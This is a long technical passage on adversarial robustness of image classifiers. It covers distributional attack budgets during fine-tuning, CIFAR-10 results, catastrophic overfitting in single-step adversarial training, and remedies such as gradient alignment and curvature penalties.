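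The agreement term is a problem for the linear estimate because its divergence is never negative and is zero when the image hasn't moved. Its gradient at the clean image is therefore zero, and the slope theorem applied to this term alone gives Υ = 0 for every network. Comparing the sensitivities of different images requires gradients of a classification loss such as cross-entropy, or gradients at images that have been moved slightly.

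The divergence term does have an advantage over cross-entropy as a target for the attack, because an attacker gains most from changing images the network is uncertain about, whereas the cross-entropy gradient is largest on images the network confidently gets wrong. In a two-class network that gives the correct label probability P, changing the difference between the two class scores by a small amount s gives a divergence of about ½P(1 − P)s². The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 at the decision boundary and about 0.05 when P is 0.95 or 0.05.

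### Why a batch cannot be attacked alone

A pointwise attack treats each image separately, so it can run on one batch at a time. The order-2 attack from the 2023 paper by Bai and colleagues uses two quantities that depend on the whole data set: Υ and the root mean square d of all the movements so far, which appears in the attack's rescaling factor δ/d.

He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) give this rescaling for a related method in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, but print the factor as max(1, δ/d). It should be min(1, δ/d), because max(1, δ/d) leaves movements that exceed the budget unchanged and enlarges those within it.

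Attacking the whole dataset is slow but possible when the network is fixed. During training, the parameters change after every batch, so the attack would have to start again each time. With 40,000 training images in batches of 128, a 20-step attack on all of them takes about 6,300 gradient passes for a single update of θ.

### Giving each batch a budget

Bai and colleagues give batch B the budget

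δ_B = δ Υ_B / Υ,

where Υ_B is the sensitivity computed on that batch alone. They estimate Υ from a random 10% of the training data.

The rule follows from the worst-case shift in the slope theorem. At order 2, that shift moves an image with gradient size g by δg/Υ, so the mean squared movement within batch B is δ²Υ_B²/Υ² = δ_B². At a general order p, the same calculation gives δ_B = δ(Υ_B/Υ)^(q−1), so every batch gets δ when p = ∞.

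Suppose the training data consist of two batches of equal size with sensitivities 1 and 3. Then Υ = √((1 + 9)/2) = √5 ≈ 2.24.

| | Sensitivity | Budget | Budget squared | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 1 | 0.45δ | 0.2δ² | 0.45δ |
| Second batch | 3 | 1.34δ | 1.8δ² | 4.02δ |
| Both together | 2.24 | δ | δ² | 2.24δ |

The squared budgets average to δ², as the constraint requires, although the budgets themselves average only 0.89δ. With δ = 8/255, the two batches get budgets of about 3.6/255 and 10.7/255. The average first-order gain is √5 δ, the same as for an attack on all the data at once, so splitting the data into batches does not weaken the attack to first order.

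Giving both batches a budget of δ would also respect the overall limit, but the gain would be 2δ, about 11% less. Random batches differ much less than these two. For example, if the squared gradient sizes have a standard deviation three times their mean, the budgets of batches of 128 images vary by only about 13%, and equal budgets would lose less than 1% of the first-order gain. They would lose about 18% if one image in a hundred had a gradient of size 1 and the rest had a gradient of zero. The rule therefore matters mainly when a few images dominate Υ.

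An error in Υ changes the budget that the network trains against. If the estimate is 10% too low, every batch gets a budget 11% too large. With 4,000 sampled images, the error should usually be small. The typical error is about 2% in the example where the standard deviation is three times the mean, and about 8% when one image in a hundred accounts for all the gradient.

### One step of fine-tuning

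For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate Υ for the current network, and compute Υ_B from the batch.
2. Set the batch's budget to δΥ_B/Υ.
3. Run a 20-step order-2 attack on the batch, with the batch's budget in place of δ.
4. Update θ to lower the loss on the clean images and the disagreement between the clean and attacked outputs.

The linear estimate sets each batch's share of the budget before the attack starts. Within a batch, each step applies the same first-order rule to new gradients, so the attack can still change each image's share of the budget and the direction in which it is perturbed.

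With batches of 128, one update takes a little over 50 gradient passes, including those for estimating Υ. This is less than 1% of the 6,300 passes that the whole-data attack takes, but nearly five times as many as the original TRADES takes with its ten-step attack. Even if Υ were updated rarely, the method would take about ten times as many passes as training on a single shift from the linear estimate.

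### What the batch limits prevent

The squared budgets average to δ², so an attack that stays within them is allowed under the order-2 threat. Bai and colleagues find this attack weaker than the full order-2 attack on the networks they later fine-tune.

An attack can't move budget between batches once it has begun. Suppose each of two batches contains one image. Moving the first by a distance m raises its loss by m + 10m², and moving the second raises its loss by 3m. The gradients at the clean images are 1 and 3, as in the table. At δ = 0.3 the rule allows movements of 0.13 and 0.40, which raise the average loss by 0.76. If an attacker uses the whole budget on the first image, that image can move by 0.42, and the average loss rises by 1.11.

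A batch with many images that the network classifies confidently is likely to get a small budget, even if the images are fragile, because their cross-entropy gradients are small. Fine-tuning then does little to train the network against attacks that concentrate on such images. Larger batches reduce the problem because the attack can reallocate the budget among more images.

### Results on CIFAR-10

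Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five published CIFAR-10 networks for at most 20 epochs, with ℓ∞ movements and δ = 8/255. The original TRADES network improved most clearly.

| Accuracy of the TRADES network | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.92% | 83.71% | −1.21 |
| Pointwise attack | 57.05% | 59.99% | +2.94 |
| Order-2 attack | 42.99% | 50.53% | +7.54 |

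After fine-tuning, the network classifies 754 more of the 10,000 test images correctly under the order-2 attack and 121 fewer without an attack. It kept 51% of its clean accuracy under that attack before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards. The choice of test images can't explain changes this large, since the standard error of each accuracy is about half a percentage point.

The difference between pointwise and order-2 accuracy also fell, from 14.1 to 9.5 points. This drop is consistent with the network having become more robust on the images where an order-2 attack concentrates its budget, but a general improvement in robustness could also explain part of it.

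The three networks that had originally been trained on more than the CIFAR-10 images did less well than the others, and lost pointwise accuracy. Bai and colleagues note that improvements were smaller for networks pre-trained on huge synthetic data sets, and that they fine-tuned on only the original training images. The losses probably occurred because a network trained on millions of images begins to overfit when its training continues on a few tens of thousands. Fine-tuning on the larger data would test this.

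For such a network, the method increases robustness to distributional attacks but reduces robustness to pointwise attacks, so an owner who mainly expects pointwise attacks has no reason to use it.

### Testing with the attack used in training

The order-2 accuracies use the multi-step attack with the rectified loss, an attack from the same family as the one used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can make a network resist one family of attacks without making it equally robust to others, for example if its gradients become less useful for finding nearby errors.

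The number of attack steps alone noticeably changes the measured accuracy. A network published by Gowal and colleagues in 2020 has an order-2 accuracy of 50.99% under the 20-step attack in the 2025 paper, while Bai and colleagues measured 48.51% under 50 steps in 2023. The difference of 2.5 points is a third of the TRADES network's improvement.

Le and colleagues' search for nearby errors, which divides the budget only after finding them, makes a much larger difference. They attacked the published versions of two of the five networks, both WideResNet-28-10, under the same order-2 threat.

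| Network before fine-tuning | Clean | Rectified attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 92.16% | 50.96% | 35.17% |
| Wang and colleagues | 92.44% | 52.34% | 34.73% |

The new attack lowers the two accuracies by a further 15.8 and 17.6 points, more than twice the TRADES network's improvement from fine-tuning. It also reverses which network is more accurate.

The improvement may still be real despite these figures. The original and fine-tuned networks would presumably both have lower accuracy under a stronger attack, and the difference between them could shrink, disappear or grow. But 50.53% is almost certainly well above the fine-tuned TRADES network's true order-2 accuracy. Le and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned networks. Doing so would be fairly easy, since their attack took 13 or 14 minutes on one graphics processor for each of the two networks in the table.

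### The missing control

Fine-tuning gives the network both a new objective and up to 20 more epochs of training. The effects of the two could be separated by fine-tuning the same network for the same time with the ordinary pointwise TRADES objective. Bai and colleagues compare each network only before and after their own fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much of the change comes from the distributional attacker.

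The rise in pointwise accuracy makes this a concern. The TRADES network had already been trained against pointwise attacks, yet its accuracy against them rose almost three points from training aimed at another threat. One possible reason is that the distributional attacker moves some images further than 8/255, and training on those images also helps against pointwise attacks. Another is that any further training would have improved the published network, perhaps because of its original learning rate or stopping point.

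A second control would use pointwise TRADES with a larger budget, such as 12/255. Under an order-2 budget of 8/255, an attacker can move almost half of the images by 12/255 and leave the rest unchanged, so a network trained at the larger pointwise budget might resist order-2 attacks just as well. If it did, the batch budgets would be unnecessary. A third control would give every batch the same order-2 budget, which would test the rule itself and avoid computing Υ.

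The distributional objective probably accounts for some of the 7.5-point gain, because order-2 accuracy rose much more than pointwise accuracy. The size of that share is unknown.

### Larger data sets and training from scratch

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the fine-tuning results. The experiments cover only CIFAR-10, and Bai and colleagues leave training from scratch to later work. Starting from a robust network makes the problem easier, because adversarial training has already smoothed the loss. In an untrained network the gradients change quickly, so both Υ and the batch budgets could be unstable.

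Networks trained for pointwise robustness have room for improvement on larger data sets. Le and colleagues attacked four such networks on CIFAR-100 at an order-2 budget of 8/255 and four on ImageNet at 4/255. Average accuracy was about 23% on CIFAR-100 and 35% on ImageNet under the rectified attack, and 9% and 18% under their own attack. It is unknown how far fine-tuning could raise these figures.

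The closest later work on training, by He and colleagues, is in finance. They train networks to hedge an option, which means trading the underlying share to offset the risk of having sold the option. Their training objective is the loss on attacked price paths plus a multiple of the loss on the original paths. Unlike the fine-tuning experiments, theirs include networks trained in the ordinary way on the same data.

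The experiments used simulated paths from the Heston model, in which the volatility of the share price is random. With 5,000 training paths, networks trained against attacks on both price and volatility had an average loss of 2.86 on unaltered test paths, compared with 6.21 for ordinary training. With much more data, both methods approached a loss of about 1.95. The pattern was similar when the model's parameters changed by up to 10%.

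This is good evidence that distributional training can help when data are scarce. It is consistent with the earlier result that robust training brings no first-order gain on unshifted data, because that result assumes a large sample relative to the number of parameters. However, the comparison with ordinary training does not show that the distributional budget caused the improvement, since pointwise attacks or a standard regulariser might also have prevented the overfitting.

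He and colleagues also tried an attack that updates each path's share of the budget separately from its direction. On an ordinarily trained network, with attacks on the price only and δ = 0.5, this attack raised the loss from 1.93 to 8.07, while updating both together, as the attack on images does, raised it to 7.54. The two attacks had almost the same effect for budgets up to 0.05. Separate updates might therefore also give a stronger training attack for images at large budgets.

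The evidence from real markets is more limited. The main test used one price path from March 2020 for each of five companies. Adversarial training improved the result for all five when the training paths came from a model with fixed parameters. When the training paths already included a range of parameters, it improved the result for three companies and slightly worsened it for two.

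## What goes wrong when a model is trained on a linear estimate?

For a fixed network, the error of the first-order estimate depends on how quickly the gradient changes near the data. Training changes the network, so it also changes the error. Minimising V(0) + δΥ lowers the loss and its slope at the training points, but the objective doesn't limit the loss a short distance away.

Suppose the only data point is x = 0, each point can move by at most 8/255, and one candidate model has the loss 1 − cos(50x). At x = 0, both the loss and its gradient, 50 sin(50x), are zero, so the estimate is 0. At x = 8/255, however, 50x is about 1.57 and the loss is 0.998. A second model has the loss 0.1 + x, for which the estimate, 0.131, is exact. Minimizing the estimate selects the first model, although its worst-case loss is more than seven times as high.

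Training on images shifted by one gradient step has a similar weakness. Take the loss 1 − cos(200x) and a data point at x = 0.001. The gradient there is positive, so the attack moves the point up by 8/255, almost exactly one period. The loss is 0.020 before the move and 0.018 after it, so the attack appears to do nothing. Yet the loss reaches its maximum of 2 at a point less than 4/255 from the original.

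Both examples depend on the remainder, the part of the change in loss that the gradient at the data misses:

R(x, z) = f(x + z) − f(x) − ⟨∇f(x), z⟩ = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇f(x + tz) − ∇f(x), z⟩ dt.

For a fixed model, a bound L on the gradient's rate of change keeps the linear estimate's error of order δ². L can grow during training, and the linear objective does not penalize this growth.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, also called gradient obfuscation, occurs when a network still makes errors on nearby inputs but its gradients are no longer useful for finding them. The gradients may be tiny, or they may change direction so quickly that following them does not lead to an error.

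Scaling is enough to produce tiny gradients. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 1 on every training image, and an attacker can lower it to −1. With the logistic loss, the clean loss is 0.31 and the attacked loss is 1.31. Now multiply all the network's scores by 10. No classification changes, with or without the attack. The clean loss falls to 0.00005 and the gradient becomes about 600 times smaller, so both terms of the estimate are now close to zero, while the attacked loss rises to 10. (Scaling also raises the loss on misclassified images, which limits the effect when there are many of them.)

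Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness for this reason. Several of the gradient-penalty networks described earlier kept much of their accuracy under AutoAttack, so masking isn't inevitable. The clearest failures come from adversarial training with single-step attacks.

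### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on single-step attacks can suddenly lose its accuracy against multi-step attacks, while its accuracy against the training attack stays high or rises. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested it with a 50-step attack restarted from 10 random points.

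| Training attack | Clean | Attacked | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
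| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one such collapse at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the single-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the multi-step loss was never more than 5% above the single-step loss. The linear approximation was therefore good for most of the run, and checking it at epoch 20 would not have revealed a problem.

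Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the two gradients became almost perpendicular. The same thing happened with a budget of 10/255 in a network with only four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

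*SORA* examines the loss after a collapse by attacking a network trained at 8/255 with single steps of other sizes, including steps in the reverse direction. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, much as in the example with 1 − cos(200x). The network had fitted the step size used in training but failed at some smaller ones.

Ordinary training does not repair the damage because the training loss is nearly the same for robust and collapsed weights, so its gradient does little to push the weights back. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, compared the weights during a collapse with their moving average, which stayed robust. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under a ten-step attack.

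*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation. It treats the collapse as overfitting to a trigger, as in a backdoor attack, where a particular pattern in the input controls the output. This is compatible with a curved loss surface, since a network can respond to the pattern in single-step perturbations without being robust to any others.

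### Random starts and shorter steps

Varied training attacks don't seem to be essential, although Wong and colleagues thought that random starts worked by adding variety. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion made multi-step attacks less varied by forcing every pixel change to be exactly plus or minus 8/255. Training on these attacks gave 50.6% accuracy, against 50.5% for the usual ones.

They attribute the benefit of random starts to smaller perturbations. After clipping to the budget, a 10/255 step from a random start moves an image the same Euclidean distance, on average, as a step of about 7/255 from the original image. Training with 7/255 steps from the original image, stopped early, gave 45.4% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 45.6% for random starts and 36.4% for the full 8/255 step. The second-order remainder grows with the square of the distance, so shortening the step from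 8/255 to 7/255 reduces it by nearly a quarter.

Shorter steps do not change the curvature of the loss, so the problem returns at larger budgets. In these experiments, random starts raised the largest budget that worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Random starts may not help reliably even at smaller budgets. On ImageNet at 6/255, the network trained with them collapsed to 0.1% accuracy, while plain single-step training reached 20.6%, though each was run only once.

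*SORA* instead adjusts the step to the curvature. Let v be the slope of the loss along the attack direction at the attacked image, divided by the slope at the starting point. If v is below 1 and the loss is quadratic along this direction, the loss peaks at 1/(1 − v) times the current step. For example, if v = −1 after a step of 8/255, the peak is at 4/255. The method keeps a running average of v, uses this formula to set the largest allowed step, and draws a random step for each pixel between zero and that maximum. Training already computes the gradients needed for v, so the adjustment takes almost no extra time.

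### Aligning gradients across the allowed region

GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, adds a penalty proportional to

E[ 1 − cos( ∇f(X), ∇f(X + η) ) ],

where η is a random movement within the budget. If the gradient were the same throughout the region, the remainder would be zero, as the integral above shows.

GradAlign penalizes changes in the gradient's direction but not in its size. For the one-dimensional loss e^(100x) with a data point at 0, the gradient is positive everywhere, so the penalty is zero. But at 8/255 the loss is 23, while the linear estimate is 4.1. A single-step attack still finds the worst point because it uses only the gradient's direction. GradAlign therefore suits training on shifted images better than training on the linear estimate V(0) + δΥ, where the size of the remainder also matters.

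GradAlign needs double backpropagation, so training with it took about three times as long as plain single-step training. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* that aligning the network's raw class scores instead of its gradients halved the training time and worked better. They then removed the alignment term and kept only the noise on the images.

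High alignment may also be unnecessary. In experiments with a simple network, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found that keeping the loss close to linear might be enough to prevent a collapse but isn't required. A low alignment score is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the network has failed.

### Penalising the remainder itself

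Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the largest remainder within the budget,

γ(x) = max { |R(x, z)| : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }.

For 1 − cos(50x) at 0, the remainder γ is 0.998, which is the amount that the linear estimate misses. By the definition of γ, no attack can raise the loss by more than the gradient term plus γ. The training objective therefore adds a multiple of each of these two terms to the ordinary loss.

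With cross-entropy, γ also limits the gradient term. Cross-entropy curves as the class scores change, so the loss can be nearly linear around an image only if the scores hardly change there. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and γ is 0.01, the gradient term is at most about 0.15, ignoring higher-order errors. Training with γ alone, using two gradient steps to find it, gave 44.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training gave 0.0% with one or two steps and about 46% with four or more.

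Two-step adversarial training doesn't always fail this way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 48.4% with it at the same budget, and they attribute the difference mainly to their learning-rate schedule and step size.

The penalty's strongest result is on ImageNet at 4/255, where a network trained with two steps per image kept 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for 30-step adversarial training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors. At 16/255, however, accuracy under attack was about 6% for both methods, and the penalty's clean accuracy was 13 points lower. The search for γ uses gradients, so it can miss a large remainder where the loss surface is highly curved.

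### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalise the squared change in the gradient over a finite step,

‖∇f(x + hz) − ∇f(x)‖²,

where z is a direction in which the loss tends to curve strongly. For small h this is h²‖Hz‖², where H is the Hessian with respect to the image. The exact second-order term in the worst-case loss contains zᵀHz along the attack direction, and this cannot be large if Hz is small. The finite step also picks up changes at the kinks of max(u, 0), which the Hessian misses.

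To see why curvature matters, suppose the loss is quadratic near an image, with gradient size G and largest curvature ν, and must rise by c before the classification changes. The Euclidean movement needed is then at least

(G/ν) ( √(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1 ).

With G = 1, c = 0.5 and ν = 100, this distance is 0.090. Reducing the gradient to zero increases it only to 0.100, whereas reducing the curvature to 10 increases it to 0.23. When curvature is high, a gradient penalty can therefore eliminate the gradient and still hardly improve robustness.

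A ResNet-18 trained with the curvature penalty and no adversarial training reached 36.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for multi-step adversarial training. The penalty compares gradients at only two points, so it can miss a bend in the loss between them. In the example with 1 − cos(200x), the gradient is 39.7 at the data point and 38.0 after a full step, so the penalty is small, but the measure γ is above 2.

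Andriushchenko and Flammarion added three of these penalties to single-step training. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step attack with the same perturbation budget as in training, averaged over five runs.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step, no penalty | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Single-step with squared gradient norm | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| Single-step with curvature penalty | 47.25% | 25.38% |
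| Single-step with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Ten-step | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the choice of penalty hardly matters. At 16/255, penalising the gradient's size works much worse than penalising its changes. Results with the size penalty also varied by 11 points between runs, which suggests that some runs collapsed. If the remainder causes the failure, we would expect more trouble at the larger budget, because doubling the budget quadruples a second-order remainder but only doubles the linear term.

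### How close single-step training has come

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty fast methods and trained them with the same networks, data and schedule. Pan's later paper gives the budget as 8/255 and adds a new method. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with times converted to hours. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Hours, CIFAR-10 |
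|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 1.95 |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 1.05 |
| LIET (removes label information from training attacks) | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 0.72 |
| NuAT (penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs) | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 0.82 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 1.56 |
| ELLE (penalises departure from linearity) | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% | 0.82 |

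At 8/255, the best single-step methods now match multi-step training in a third to a half of the time, whereas in 2020 they were several points behind. Explicit linearity penalties did not close this gap. ELLE's CIFAR-10 result varied by 25 points between runs, and GradAlign took longer than multi-step training on Tiny-ImageNet.

Pan's method penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and also guards against collapse. After each epoch it measures accuracy under a ten-step attack on held-out images. If that accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far, it replaces the weights with their moving average. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs without the guard collapsed, and none of the four with it did. The threshold matters a lot. The one run where the guard acted ended at 50.6% accuracy, but with a threshold of 10 points the guard acted an epoch later and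 the run ended at 7.9%.

Pan calculates that the results, from only four runs, are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The guard also fails with plain single-step training, whose averaged weights eventually drift too. Pan helped develop both LIET and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

These results are for small networks at one budget. In the 2020 experiments, plain single-step training did not collapse on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the best single-step result in those experiments was more than 4 points below ten-step training, and the 2026 benchmark doesn't cover that budget. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that single-step fine-tuning is more stable than single-step training from scratch, although fine-tuning the whole network still collapsed at 16/255.

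All of these experiments used pointwise attacks. Under an order-2 budget, an image whose gradient is twice the root mean square moves by 2δ. At δ = 8/255 that is 16/255, a distance at which plain single-step training failed completely. Training on a single order-2 shift is therefore probably more likely to collapse than pointwise training at the same δ. The batch-budget method described earlier avoids much of this risk by running a 20-step attack.

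### Checking the estimate during training

A modeller who trains on a linear estimate should regularly compare it with the loss under a strong multi-step attack, using the same held-out images and the budget that matters in use. For example, if V(0) is 0.5 and δΥ is 0.3, the linear estimate is 0.8. An attacked loss of 0.85 means the remainder is still small, while a loss of 3 means the estimate no longer approximates the network's worst-case loss. Accuracy under the attack is also worth recording, because the size of the loss depends on how the network scales its scores.

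The attack used to check the network must be strong enough. During the collapse Pan studied, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack was defeating the network. The attack should also take steps much smaller than the budget, because a network can classify an image correctly after a full-size step but misclassify it after a smaller one. If the threat is distributional, the attack should be of the same order as the threat and share its budget across images.

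The collapse took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch, so the timing of checks also matters. With 49,000 training images in batches of 128, running a ten-step attack on 1,000 held-out images once per epoch adds about 10% to the gradient passes of single-step training. Running it every 50 batches would add nearly 80%. Wong and colleagues used a check that takes less computation, a five-step attack on one training batch after each epoch, and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped.

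The cosine between the gradient used to build the attack and the gradient at the attacked image can show when to run the full attack. *SORA* proposes this signal, and training already computes both gradients. In one run the cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the single-step and multi-step accuracies visibly separated. Like the curvature penalty, it compares only two points, so it can't replace the attack. The modeller should also save the weights often, because single-step training rarely recovers by itself after a collapse.

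The finished network needs a different test from the one used during training. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under the ten-step attack stayed high on the held-out images even though the network was no longer robust on the test set. AutoAttack is a reasonable choice for pointwise budgets, partly because one of its attacks does not use gradients, which masking makes uninformative.
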